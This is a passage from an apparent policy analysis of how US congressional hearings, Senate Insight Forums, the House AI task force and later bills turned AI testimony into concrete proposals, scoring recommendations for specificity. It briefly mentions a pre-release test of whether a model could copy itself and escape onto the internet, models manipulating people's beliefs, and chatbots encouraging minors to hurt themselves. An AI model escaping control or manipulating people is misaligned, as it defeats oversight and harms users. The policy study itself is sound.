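| Marcus | More funding for research on AI that can reason about its own conduct | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
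| Altman | A new agency must license work above "a certain scale of capabilities" and may withdraw licenses | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Altman | Models must pass tests for dangerous capabilities before deployment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Altman | Independent experts must audit models against the safety standards | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Both scores of 4 are generous. Marcus gets the point for scope because he spoke of introducing something to 100 million people, though he may have meant that only as an illustration. Altman gave one example of a test, which was whether a model could copy itself and escape onto the internet, and offered to send Kennedy's office a longer list.

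Answers to two broader questions at the same hearing scored lower. Durbin asked Altman what Congress had learned from Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. Altman's reply scored 0. He said he didn't yet know the right answer, that a new technology needed a new framework, and that he would love to work on it with the senators.

The other broad question came from Chris Coons, who asked Montgomery what approach Congress should take to AI that could influence elections, and whether the European Union's was right. She said any algorithm used in elections should come with disclosures about its data and performance. Her answer scores 2, for the action and the scope. Her answers to Kennedy also scored 2, so his demand for specifics didn't raise her score. Coons had named a particular use of AI, which may have helped her be definite about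 scope.

Kennedy's question may simply have given the other two witnesses, who scored higher, an opportunity to state fairly definite ideas they already had. In his opening statement, Marcus had already recommended independent safety evaluations before release, and Altman had already raised licensing and testing. Both also answered after hearing Kennedy press Montgomery for details. One exchange isn't enough to separate the effect of the question from the effect of the witness.

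### How the licensing proposal took shape

In his opening statement, Altman said that the government "might consider" licensing and testing for models above some capability threshold. He didn't say who would issue the licenses or where the threshold should be. Several senators had to ask questions to get these details.

Marcus proposed a cabinet-level organization for AI in answer to Durbin. Graham then compared AI companies to the builders of nuclear power plants and suggested an agency that could issue and revoke licenses. Altman agreed. When Kennedy asked for reforms two turns later, Altman's proposal included a new agency with that power, so at least one part of his proposal had first come up in a senator's question.

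Hirono doubted that anyone could design a license for such a broad technology. She noted that Congress could require labels on AI-generated images without a licensing system. Altman replied that he wanted licensing for much more powerful future systems, not for the models available at the time.

Ossoff, the eleventh senator to ask questions, was the first to ask Altman to define the systems a law would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing used to build a model, though the figure would have to change as methods improved. He preferred a threshold based on what a model could do. Ossoff asked which capabilities. Altman offered to follow up later, but Ossoff pressed him to "opine", and Altman named two: influencing people's behavior or beliefs, and helping to create new biological agents.

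These answers raise the licensing proposal's score from 3 to 4, although the first capability, persuasion, would cause problems. Altman had told Hawley earlier that the ability of "these models" to manipulate and persuade was among his greatest concerns. If existing models could already persuade people, a license triggered by persuasion might apply to them too, despite what he had told Hirono. Nobody asked him what level of persuasion should require a license, which a workable law would have to specify.

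Peter Welch, the last senator in the first round, asked about the dangers of creating an agency. Altman said it could slow American companies while China moved ahead, or burden small firms with rules that only large ones could afford to follow. Marcus added the risk of regulatory capture, in which an agency ends up serving the companies it oversees. By then the senators had discussed most parts of a licensing bill, but in pieces spread over nearly three hours of testimony.

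### Longer rounds, second rounds and staff questioning

Giving each member more time may help, but members can also fill a longer round with their own remarks. Kennedy probably benefited from his seven minutes, since even then he cut Marcus short to make sure he heard from Altman. In the same hearing, Hawley spoke for about 450 words, mostly on a study of whether language models could predict public opinion, before he finished asking whether people should worry about elections. Altman answered in about 270 words.

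A second round lets members follow up on what they have heard. Only three of the thirteen senators asked questions in the second round on May 16, but it produced one of the most complete proposals of the day. Hawley, who expected the industry to gain control of any new agency, suggested that Congress let people sue AI companies in federal court if generative AI harmed them. The proposal scores 4, with the courts as enforcer.

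Marcus objected that lawsuits could take a decade or more and wouldn't deal well with harms such as mass misinformation, where no single false statement does much damage. Hawley thought the threat of a lawsuit would change companies' behavior sooner. Blumenthal connected the idea to a duty of care that Montgomery had suggested, which would help settle when a company was at fault. This exchange came closer to designing a law than most of the first round had, perhaps because fewer people were taking part.

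Committees could also let staff ask questions, as House rules already allow. A lawyer with half an hour could have asked Altman about the agency, the threshold and the tests in order, without waiting for eleven senators. That is a reasonable expectation, but neither large study tests it, because Park scored only members' statements and Rudra and colleagues compared questioners by party. Members may also be reluctant to give up time that brings them publicity.

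### Written questions

Questions for the record are written, so the five-minute limit does not apply. After the May hearing, four senators sent Altman such questions, and he replied on June 22. In *Questions for the Record*, Altman (2023) gave one answer that was more specific than his spoken testimony and another that was less specific.

The better answer was to Durbin, who asked which features of a liability framework mattered most. Altman wrote that AI services, companies that build on them, and users should each be responsible for the choices they control. He suggested asking whether a developer had set clear limits and built reasonable safeguards, and whether a user had tried to get around them. His spoken answer to Durbin scored 0. The written answer scores 2 because it names the parties and divides responsibility among them, but doesn't specify which harms count or who would decide.

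Altman's written answer on licensing was vaguer than his answer at the hearing. He supported registration, disclosure and licensing for future generations of "the most highly capable foundation models", but wrote that how to define these models was an open question. He didn't mention the new agency or the two capabilities he had named for Ossoff. The written answer scores 2, down from 4. Altman sent the same text to Durbin and Kennedy, although they had worded their questions about regulation differently.

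Kennedy also asked in writing for the list Altman had offered him, "a specific list of tests" that a model must pass before release. Altman described OpenAI's own procedures instead. A safety board reviewed the most novel models, and the company sometimes set numerical targets, such as the percentage of harmful requests a model should refuse. At other times it relied on broader judgments about whether it understood the risks well enough. He attached a long document on the testing of GPT-4, the company's latest model. His answers added a good deal of information about OpenAI's testing to the record, but no list that Congress could have turned into a legal requirement.

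## Forums, roundtables and task forces used alongside hearings

Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was Senate majority leader in 2023, thought ordinary hearings were a poor way to prepare AI legislation. He planned a series of "AI Insight Forums" where experts would talk to each other and look for solutions "while senators and our staffs and others just listen", according to VentureBeat's *Senate begins private AI meetings*. The format would drop the short question rounds and the public audience for members' speeches. If those features keep hearings vague, the forums should have produced more specific policy.

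### The Insight Forums of 2023

Schumer hosted the forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. They held nine forums between September 13 and December 6, 2023, all closed to the press and the public. The hosts later counted more than 150 experts. In *2023's most pleasant surprise*, Lazzaro (2023) put the number of guests at 165. The subjects included jobs, elections, copyright, national security and "doomsday scenarios".

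The first forum was the most famous and allowed the least discussion. Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Altman were among 22 guests, and more than 65 senators came, according to *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023). *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) reported that each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, and the senators could not ask questions. When Schumer asked whether the government needed to play a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand, but they disagreed about what that role should be. Some wanted a new agency, others preferred existing bodies such as NIST, and IBM's chief executive opposed licensing.

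Later forums had between 15 and 21 guests and allowed more conversation, but time was still short. The fourth, on high-impact uses of AI, gave 16 guests two hours, an average of at most seven and a half minutes each. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about discrimination by banks' algorithms but didn't get another turn. Several people in the room told Miller that the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI got a notable amount of airtime, partly because the format let people speak more freely than at a hearing.

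Schumer opened the eighth forum by asking 17 guests to give, in thirty seconds or less, their "p(doom)", the probability that advanced AI would end in catastrophe. Russell objected that the outcome was something to decide rather than predict. He also noticed that almost all the guests who answered zero had a financial interest in AI. The second hour was for solutions, though some guests wanted more time on them. Only two senators besides the hosts attended any part of the forum.

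Some of the discussion was more specific. At the sixth forum, senators asked whether AI companies should be liable only for negligence or for any harm they caused, and how to divide liability among training-data suppliers, model developers and companies that build applications on the models. One guest, Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, said most people agreed that liability should fall on whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University professor, thought what guests said at the fourth forum was more concrete than President Biden's executive order, issued two days earlier.

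The seventh forum discussed a draft bill, the NO FAKES Act, on unauthorized digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. The actors' union endorsed its protections. The Motion Picture Association wanted stronger safeguards for free speech before it would support the bill, and its lawyer was already working on them with the sponsors' staff. The draft bill, like the draft guidance for agencies, gave people specific text to object to.

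### Objections to the closed format

Hawley refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended the first forum but complained to reporters that senators had to sit there "and ask no questions", according to Michigan Public (2023). Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023) reported that more than 70 artists who use generative AI wrote to Schumer asking for a say. Schumer defended the guest list as balanced.

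The forums as a series were more balanced than the first one. Public figures from well-known technology companies made up around 60 percent of the guests at the first forum. Over the first six, industry supplied 44 of 108 guests, or 41 percent, compared with nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from universities. Industry's share was similar at the Judiciary subcommittee's six public hearings on AI. The national security forum was less balanced, with two civil liberties groups and one union among its 21 guests.

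The secrecy was only partial, since the hosts published links to guests' written statements. But there is no public transcript, so outsiders can read what a guest recommended but not the discussion when a senator asked about it.

Mike Capps, the head of an AI company, defended the forums' privacy after attending the seventh one. He told Lazzaro that the senators were well informed, that about 80 staff members were taking notes, and that nobody was trying to produce a partisan television clip. This is one guest's impression, but it fits the research on grandstanding. The first forum made poor use of its privacy. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* argued that prepared remarks by chief executives would do little to help lawmakers ask questions without fear of looking uninformed.

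Public hearings held that same week dealt more directly with legislation. According to Mintz's *Leader Schumer Holds Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023), Blumenthal and Hawley explained their framework for an AI law at one, and the Senate Commerce Committee examined a range of consumer protection bills at another.

### The Senate roadmap

The four hosts published their policy roadmap as the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group on May 15, 2024. About a third of its 31 pages list the guests. *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap* (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024) sorts the roadmap's recommendations into funding, new legislation and further study. In many of the recommendations, the group asks a Senate committee to "consider" or "explore" something.

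The table shows scores for five recommendations, chosen to cover all three kinds. Neither Congress nor a committee counts as the actor, so a request for legislation earns points only for what the law would require.

| Roadmap recommendation | Kind | Actor | Action | Scope or trigger | Enforcer or penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend at least $32 billion a year on nondefense AI innovation | Spending | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
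| The Comptroller General should report on federal laws and regulations that affect AI innovation | Study | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Work out when the law should require testing of AI models before release | Study | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Consider banning the use of AI for social scoring | Binding rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Make sure existing protections against child sexual abuse material cover AI-generated material | Binding rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

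The measure scores the first and last rows strictly. It gives no credit for the $32 billion, the most definite part of the spending request, because "innovation" could cover almost anything. The senators took that figure from an earlier national commission on AI, not from the forums. In the last row, existing law already specifies who must obey and who prosecutes, so counting its contents would raise the score to 4. There is no such law for the ban on social scoring, and the roadmap doesn't specify whether the ban would apply to governments, companies or both.

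The row on testing is the most disappointing. Altman's and Amodei's proposals for compulsory tests before release had each scored 4. The first forum had shown broad support for independent assessments, according to one attendee. Eight months later, the roadmap encouraged companies to test their systems voluntarily and asked committees to develop a framework for deciding when testing should be compulsory.

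The roadmap did narrow the options for regulating AI. Guests had proposed basing rules on the computing power used, the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable values it learns in training) or how the AI is used. The senators favored rules based on what a system can do, with substitute measures where tests can't establish this. That guidance is useful to a drafter, but it doesn't include a threshold for when the rules would apply.

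Leaving out a proposal can also be a decision. In *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute welcomed the fact that the roadmap largely avoided a new AI agency, mandatory licensing and mandatory audits. Opponents of those measures have no reason to regard their absence as a failure of the forums.

Civil society groups mostly disliked the roadmap. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) includes a reaction from Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser and a guest at the second forum, who called it "whittled down by compromise". Kak and Myers West, who run the AI Now Institute, called the forums "a stalling tactic". EPIC (2024) says it was part of a coalition of 53 organizations and advocates that released a shadow report. In that report, Friends of the Earth's *Put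 the Public in the Driver’s Seat*, the coalition complained that Schumer had run the forums instead of holding public hearings and marking up bills.

The charge of stalling is hard to prove. Committees kept holding AI hearings throughout the forum series, and the Senate Rules Committee took up three bills on AI in elections on the day the roadmap appeared. Schumer had said in advance that committees would turn the roadmap into more concrete legislation. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group whose president attended the sixth forum, thought that educating senators was an important result in itself. But the senators had spent three months gathering advice and another five preparing a document that left most of the hard choices to the committees.

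### The House task force

The House's Bipartisan Task Force on AI had 12 members from each party and was led by Obernolte and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Its purpose was to set out the "regulatory standards and congressional actions needed", according to *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025). The task force consulted more than 100 experts from industry, government, universities and civil society and published its report on December 17, 2024.

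The scores below use the short statements of five of the report's 85 recommendations, not the discussion that accompanies each.

| Task force recommendation | Kind | Actor | Action | Scope or trigger | Enforcer or penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies must tell people about AI's role in government functions | Binding rule | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| NIST should develop guidelines for federal AI systems | Guidance | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
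| Commission a study of the federal and state laws that affect AI in each sector | Study | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Keep humans involved when AI is used in highly consequential decisions | Binding rule | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Counter the growing harm from AI deepfakes | Unclear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both items that scored 3 concern the government's own use of AI, as did many of the more precise requests at the House Oversight hearing a year earlier. Congress can instruct an agency without deciding how to police thousands of companies. The rule on human involvement could apply to private employers and lenders, but it doesn't explicitly cover them.

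Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, hoped the task force's report would be "instructive for enlightened legislative action" (Office of Hakeem Jeffries, *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report*, 2024). But the bipartisan report didn't bind the committees that write the bills, and five months later the Energy and Commerce Committee approved a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, despite the report's caution about preemption.

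### The roundtable of April 2026

On April 16, 2026, a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on "Artificial Intelligence and American Power" with AI executives, academics and people who were introducing AI at large companies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Dave Min, 2026) describes a conversation that moved between subjects almost as quickly as a hearing does. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that a model's moral judgments could stop the American military from using lethal force. Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, raised AI's energy use and its role in the war with Iran.

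In one of the day's more direct questions about legislation, William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether it should be illegal for AI systems to create pornographic images using someone's likeness. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covered only publishing such images, which left open whether making them should be a crime too.

Several members were frightened. Anthropic had recently limited access to its Mythos model because of its hacking abilities. Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked whether anyone on the panel thought the country might be "engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, the founder of a technology think tank, didn't think AI would kill everyone, but he wanted the government to "seriously fund AI safety research". His proposal scores 1. Maxwell Frost, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he had no faith in Congress to enact "common sense guardrails".

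The panelists also made policy recommendations that the account doesn't describe, and journalists tend to pick the most striking remarks, so the roundtable may have been more specific than it appears. It still shows that members can speak frankly across party lines without getting closer to a rule.

### Seating and discussion experiments

The House had already tried to improve the format of hearings through its Select Committee on the Modernization of Congress, which had six members from each party and studied how Congress works. Ornstein (2020), a longtime scholar of Congress, told it that committees had "clung stubbornly" to the usual arrangement of members on a raised dais, witnesses at a table below and five-minute rounds. He thought the format worked reasonably well for some hearings but was limited as a way of hearing experts. Another witness, Carolyn Lukensmeyer, suggested alternating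 the parties' seats and cited the Maine House, according to the Congressional Institute's *Modernization Committee Holds Hearing on How to Improve Debate and Deliberation* (2020).

The committee first mixed its members' seats on the dais, which The Fulcrum's *House committee bucks partisan norms* described as a break with decades of practice. In June 2021 it adopted new rules and began meeting around a table, the Kitsap Daily News reported. Members could question witnesses more flexibly and follow up on each other's points. More than a year later, a member said at a hearing that the committee had gone back to the dais only once, because of technical trouble, according to the record published by the U.S. House of Representatives. A successor subcommittee kept the roundtables and mixed seating in 2023 and 2024, as the Committee on House Administration's *Modernization in the 118th Congress*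 notes.

The evidence that the seating plan helped comes mainly from the people who used it. In its final report, the House committee credits its approach with "productive working relationships". But the committee also had equal numbers from each party, held bipartisan planning retreats and negotiated the wording of its recommendations informally. Its subject was also easier than AI regulation, because changes such as a new seating plan wouldn't cost any industry billions of dollars. The effect of the seating can't be separated from these other factors.

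Burgat testified to the committee that if other panels adopted roundtables, mixed seating or freer questioning, researchers could compare the transcripts to see what kinds of questions members asked. Altman, Bengio and Russell all testified at Senate hearings and attended Insight Forums, so researchers could now do a similar study on AI by comparing what the three men proposed in each setting, at least where written statements exist.

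### Private discussion or a joint report

On present evidence, neither private discussion nor the need to write a joint report makes AI proposals more concrete. Privacy probably improved the conversation at the later forums, where guests describe the senators as attentive and their questions as good, but the improvement didn't carry over into the roadmap. The most precise recommendations in public testimony were more complete than anything in the two tables above.

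That comparison is a little unfair to the reports, because a witness can propose a license and an agency to enforce it without anyone else's consent, whereas four senators or 24 House members have to agree on every line. The Senate hosts had set out to identify areas of consensus, and the easiest way to keep a contested idea in a joint text is to ask a committee to consider it. None of the ten recommendations scored here specifies an enforcer, perhaps because agreement is hardest on that point. A joint report can add evidence of which general approaches both parties will accept, such as the roadmap's preference for rules based on capabilities.

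The roadmap was most specific where it cited a bill. It supported letting small businesses spend certain government-backed loans on software and cloud computing, and cited the bill that would do this. It also endorsed one section of another bill, which called for a review of gaps in financial regulation. The four hosts had introduced that bill themselves around the time of the second of the nine forums.

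## From testimony to bills and laws in the United States

Unlike a joint report, which can recommend that a committee "consider" a rule, a bill has to specify who must obey it. Whoever turns testimony into a bill therefore has to make many of the choices that witnesses and forum guests left open. Members of Congress have introduced many AI bills and passed few, though the numbers depend on what counts as an AI bill.

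### Counts of AI bills and laws

Congress passed 25 AI laws between 2016 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for AI. This was the highest total in the G20, ahead of South Korea's 17. According to Our World in Data's *Cumulative AI-related bills passed into law since 2016, as of 2025* (2026), software searches legislative websites for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and AI-based analysis and manual checks then identify the relevant laws. Each law counts once, so a large defense act with many AI provisions counts the same as a short law on staff training. The AI Index doesn't name the 25 laws, so the total is hard to check.

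The law firm Steptoe has a much shorter list. Its *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), last updated on August 3, 2026, covers the Congress that began in January 2025 and lists one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act. The shorter period explains most of the gap, but the definition of an AI law also matters. Congress passed a defense act with AI provisions in December 2025, according to Tech Policy Press' *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Steptoe's list leaves it out, while the AI Index's method could include it.

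Figures for bills introduced are less exact. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, put the number at "dozens" in September 2026. Steptoe's tracker has more than 120 entries, many of which combine a House bill with its Senate counterpart, and the firm says its selection is incomplete. Steptoe also counts a broad range of bills as AI bills. One entry would limit how betting companies use AI to track bets, and another would stop the construction of AI data centers.

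American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* sorts federal bills into five categories by intent and records how each would work and who would enforce it. This makes it a better starting point than a simple count for studying how concrete the bills are.

Older totals are not comparable with these. An earlier AI Index counted 173 AI measures for 2019 and 2020, but that figure includes bills that only mention AI. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) described federal progress as slow and state lawmaking as growing quickly. The next edition changed how it counted national laws, so the difference between the two editions' totals isn't a trend.

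The 2026 edition also counts witnesses at AI hearings in Congress. There were 5 in 2017, 18 in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. But the states have done most of the legislating. They passed 150 AI laws in 2025, counting only those whose final text contains the phrase "artificial intelligence".

At least eight of the unenacted measures on Steptoe's list had passed one chamber by August 2026. Five of them give modest tasks to federal agencies or the organizations they support:

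- training small businesses to use AI
- adding AI lessons to a federal learning website
- developing AI resources for small businesses at NIST
- assessing each year how terrorists might use generative AI
- testing AI as a way to track injuries from consumer products

The other three are the annual defense bill, a package on children's online safety, and a bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

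### The main AI laws since 2016

The table lists the federal laws that matter most for this history. Several are parts of much larger acts.

| Law | Date | Main AI requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Defense act for 2019 | August 13, 2018 | Creates a national commission on AI and security, and tells the Defense Department to coordinate its AI work |
| IOGAN Act | December 23, 2020 | The NSF and NIST must support research on fake media, including ways to detect it |
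| AI in Government Act | December 27, 2020 | Creates a federal center to help agencies adopt AI, and tells OMB to issue guidance |
| National AI Initiative Act | January 1, 2021 | Creates a White House office to coordinate AI research, and tells NIST to write a voluntary risk framework |
| AI Training Act | October 17, 2022 | OMB must provide AI training for federal purchasing staff |
| Advancing American AI Act | December 23, 2022 | Agencies must keep inventories of how they use AI |
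| TAKE IT DOWN Act | May 19, 2025 | Bans publishing intimate images without consent, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request |
| Defense act for 2026 | December 18, 2025 | Sets rules for military uses of AI |

Only the TAKE IT DOWN Act puts a broad new duty on private companies. The others mostly direct what federal agencies study, buy, coordinate or teach. Stanford HAI's summary lists a right for victims to sue among the TAKE IT DOWN Act's provisions, but this appears to be a mistake, since the pending DEFIANCE Act would add that right for deepfakes.

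Steptoe's tracker shows no AI law enacted in 2026 as of August 3. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The 2027 defense bill, still under negotiation in November, looked like the best chance for an AI law in 2026.

### From the 2018 House series to the laws of 2020

A law passed after a hearing may not have resulted from it. News coverage, lawsuits, lobbying or a state law may have prompted the bill instead, and witnesses often repeat ideas that staff have already heard. Dates can at least rule out a hearing as the source of text written before it.

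Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the House Oversight subcommittee's three AI hearings in 2018. They covered the state of the technology on February 14, the government's own use of AI on March 7, and public policy on April 18. In September, Hurd and the ranking member, Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, published a white paper on what they had learned. The same week, a bipartisan group of senators introduced the first version of the AI in Government Act.

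The main ideas were older than the hearings. Witnesses had asked senators for research money in 2016, and a bill to create a federal advisory committee on AI had been before Congress since December 2017. But neither of the two laws that passed had been drafted when Hurd's subcommittee met, so testimony could have influenced both. Showing that it did would require comparing the drafts with the transcripts or interviewing the staff who wrote the drafts.

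To become law, both bills needed a legislative vehicle, a bill likely to pass to which members attach other measures. The House passed the AI in Government Act on September 14, 2020, and congressional leaders put it into a large spending package that became law in December. The leaders of the House Science Committee, Eddie Bernice Johnson and Frank Lucas, had introduced the National AI Initiative Act in March. It became law as part of the annual defense bill, which President Trump vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI and Congress passed over his veto.

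The two laws later gave witnesses specific documents to discuss and criticize. OMB's draft guidance, which Nodurft went through almost clause by clause in December 2023, partly carried out the AI in Government Act. The NIST framework that Goodloe wanted agencies to follow came from the National AI Initiative Act. A modest law can therefore make later hearings more concrete.

### From licensing to audits

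Licensing is more likely to have started in testimony. No pending bill required licenses for advanced models when Altman suggested them on May 16, 2023, though senators supplied parts of the idea through their questions. On September 8, Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for an AI law that called for an independent body to license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To keep a license, a company would have to manage risks, test models before release and report incidents.

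The framework gives GPT-4 as an example of a sophisticated model. It scores 4 if that example counts as a threshold and 3 if it doesn't. The example also made the proposal broader than Altman's, since GPT-4 was already available and he had wanted licenses only for much more powerful systems.

Hawley and Blumenthal's framework was an outline, but on September 29, 2025, they introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would set up a testing program at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part before releasing an advanced model or face fines of at least $1 million a day. Like the framework, the bill would give the government a check before release, but through compulsory testing instead of a license.

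House members moved further from licensing. In June 2026, Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On July 23, Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act with five cosponsors, including Trahan (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Baeza Garcia's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026) describes the act as a stand-alone bill drawn from the broader Great American AI Act.

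Steptoe's summary shows how the FRONTIER Act's duties increase with a developer's size:

- Every developer of frontier models would publish a report when it releases a new model, and would tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
- Large developers would also register with the department, publish a plan for managing risks and pay for an independent audit each year.
- Very large developers would also hire an outside assessor to review their protection against catastrophic risks at least every six months.

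The bill would require licenses only for the outside assessors, and developers could release models without the government's permission. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, however, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or use, first for 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for 90 days under a final order. A company that violated the suspension rules would face penalties of up to $10 million a day.

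This power resembles Russell's recall proposal of July 2023, and the audits resemble Altman's proposal from that May, but the testimony was not necessarily the source. A more recent model for much of the bill is a California law, enacted in September 2025, that requires large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. Altman's license for developers was raised in a senator's question and then included in a framework, but it was largely absent from the main House proposal.

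### A deepfake law that began with a complaint

The TAKE IT DOWN Act has a clearer origin. Cruz credited the case of Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had spread fake nude images of her and whose family struggled to get them removed. He and Klobuchar introduced the bill on June 18, 2024, and he held a field hearing on the subject in Texas later that month. The idea came from someone with direct experience of the problem, but she first raised it outside a hearing.

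The text therefore predated both the Texas hearing and the House hearing of March 2025. It moved quickly by congressional standards. The Senate passed the first version on December 3, 2024, and the second became law eleven months after the first was introduced. Publishing the images became a crime immediately, but platforms had until May 19, 2026, to set up a removal process.

Because of that delay, the removal rule was not yet in force when users of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, created intimate images of people on a large scale. The episode led to investigations abroad and put new pressure on Congress, according to Tech Policy Press' *January 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. On January 13, 2026, the Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue people who knowingly make or distribute sexually explicit deepfakes of them. The bill would partly address Timmons's question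 at the April roundtable about making such images, though through lawsuits instead of prosecution. The House had not passed it by early August.

A related bill covers a wider range of deepfakes. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes a bill that would require platforms to remove AI-generated images that the people shown haven't licensed. The description fits the NO FAKES Act, which was still in the Senate two and a half years after guests at the seventh Insight Forum discussed a draft of it.

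### Companion chatbots after the September 2025 hearing

On September 16, 2025, Hawley chaired a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on harm from AI chatbots. The witnesses included parents whose children had killed or harmed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. Six weeks later, on October 28, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and create criminal penalties for companies whose products solicit sexual content from children or encourage them to hurt themselves.

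The hearing plausibly helped produce the bill, because the bill came six weeks later and its lead sponsor had chaired the hearing. But earlier in September, Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, had already introduced the CHAT Act, which would address part of the same problem by requiring age checks and other protections for minors. The advocacy group Common Sense Media had recommended in April that nobody under 18 use AI companions. In Stanford HAI's timeline, renewed attention from lawmakers and regulators began with lawsuits in August, weeks before the parents testified.

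Support for the bill grew quickly. *Hawley Bill to Protect Children from AI Chatbots Gains New Cosponsors* (2025), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, announced seven more cosponsors on December 10, bringing the number of senators behind the bill to twelve. They ranged from Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, to Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat.

The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30, 2026. Parents watched the vote, according to a release from Senator Josh Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Senator Richard Blumenthal said Congress had learned that it could not rely on technology companies to regulate themselves, according to his office's release (*Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*). Civil liberties groups objected that some of the bill's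 language was too broad (The Record, *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*). The bill specifies who must comply, what they must do, whom it protects and what the penalty is, but its definitions might cover too much.

Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican and one of the bill's lead sponsors, urged both parties' leaders to bring it to the Senate floor quickly, according to her office's *U.S. Senator Katie Britt Priorities Advanced out of Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The full Senate had not voted on it by August 3. There was also a House version, but the House focused on a different package.

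That package, the KIDS Act, passed the House by a wide margin on June 29. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) warned that the Senate had different versions of some of its measures. The chatbot section would require companies to tell minors that they are talking to AI and that the chatbot is not a licensed professional. This is much weaker than the GUARD Act's ban on companions. Several senators called the House package "toothless". In August, a Senate committee advanced four bills of its own on chatbots and addictive design, according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. The two chambers therefore had definite but different proposals on chatbots.

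### Checking where AI chips are

The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smugglers from getting advanced American AI chips into China. Members of both chambers introduced it in May 2025, before the House held its hearing that June. By then, researchers had also published ways to check a chip's location. The hearing may have drawn attention to smuggling, but it did not produce the proposal.

At first, the main dispute was whether the plan would work. The sponsors said the necessary technology existed. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which the chipmaker Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry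 Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this".

Foster supports the bill, and he said that Nvidia put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to a request for confirmation. If his account is accurate, he learned one of the most useful facts about the proposal outside any hearing. At a hearing, an Nvidia witness would have had to make the same statement in public, contradicting the company's own trade association.

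The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill in March 2026. It would require the Commerce Department to make exporters use a security mechanism within a year of enactment. The options include inspections, statements from companies, and signals that show roughly where a chip is. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) argues that "periodic" inspections could give smugglers time to move chips before an inspector arrives, and that the deadlines are too long. Rehman has no legal training, but an inspection is much weaker if the recipient knows when it will happen.

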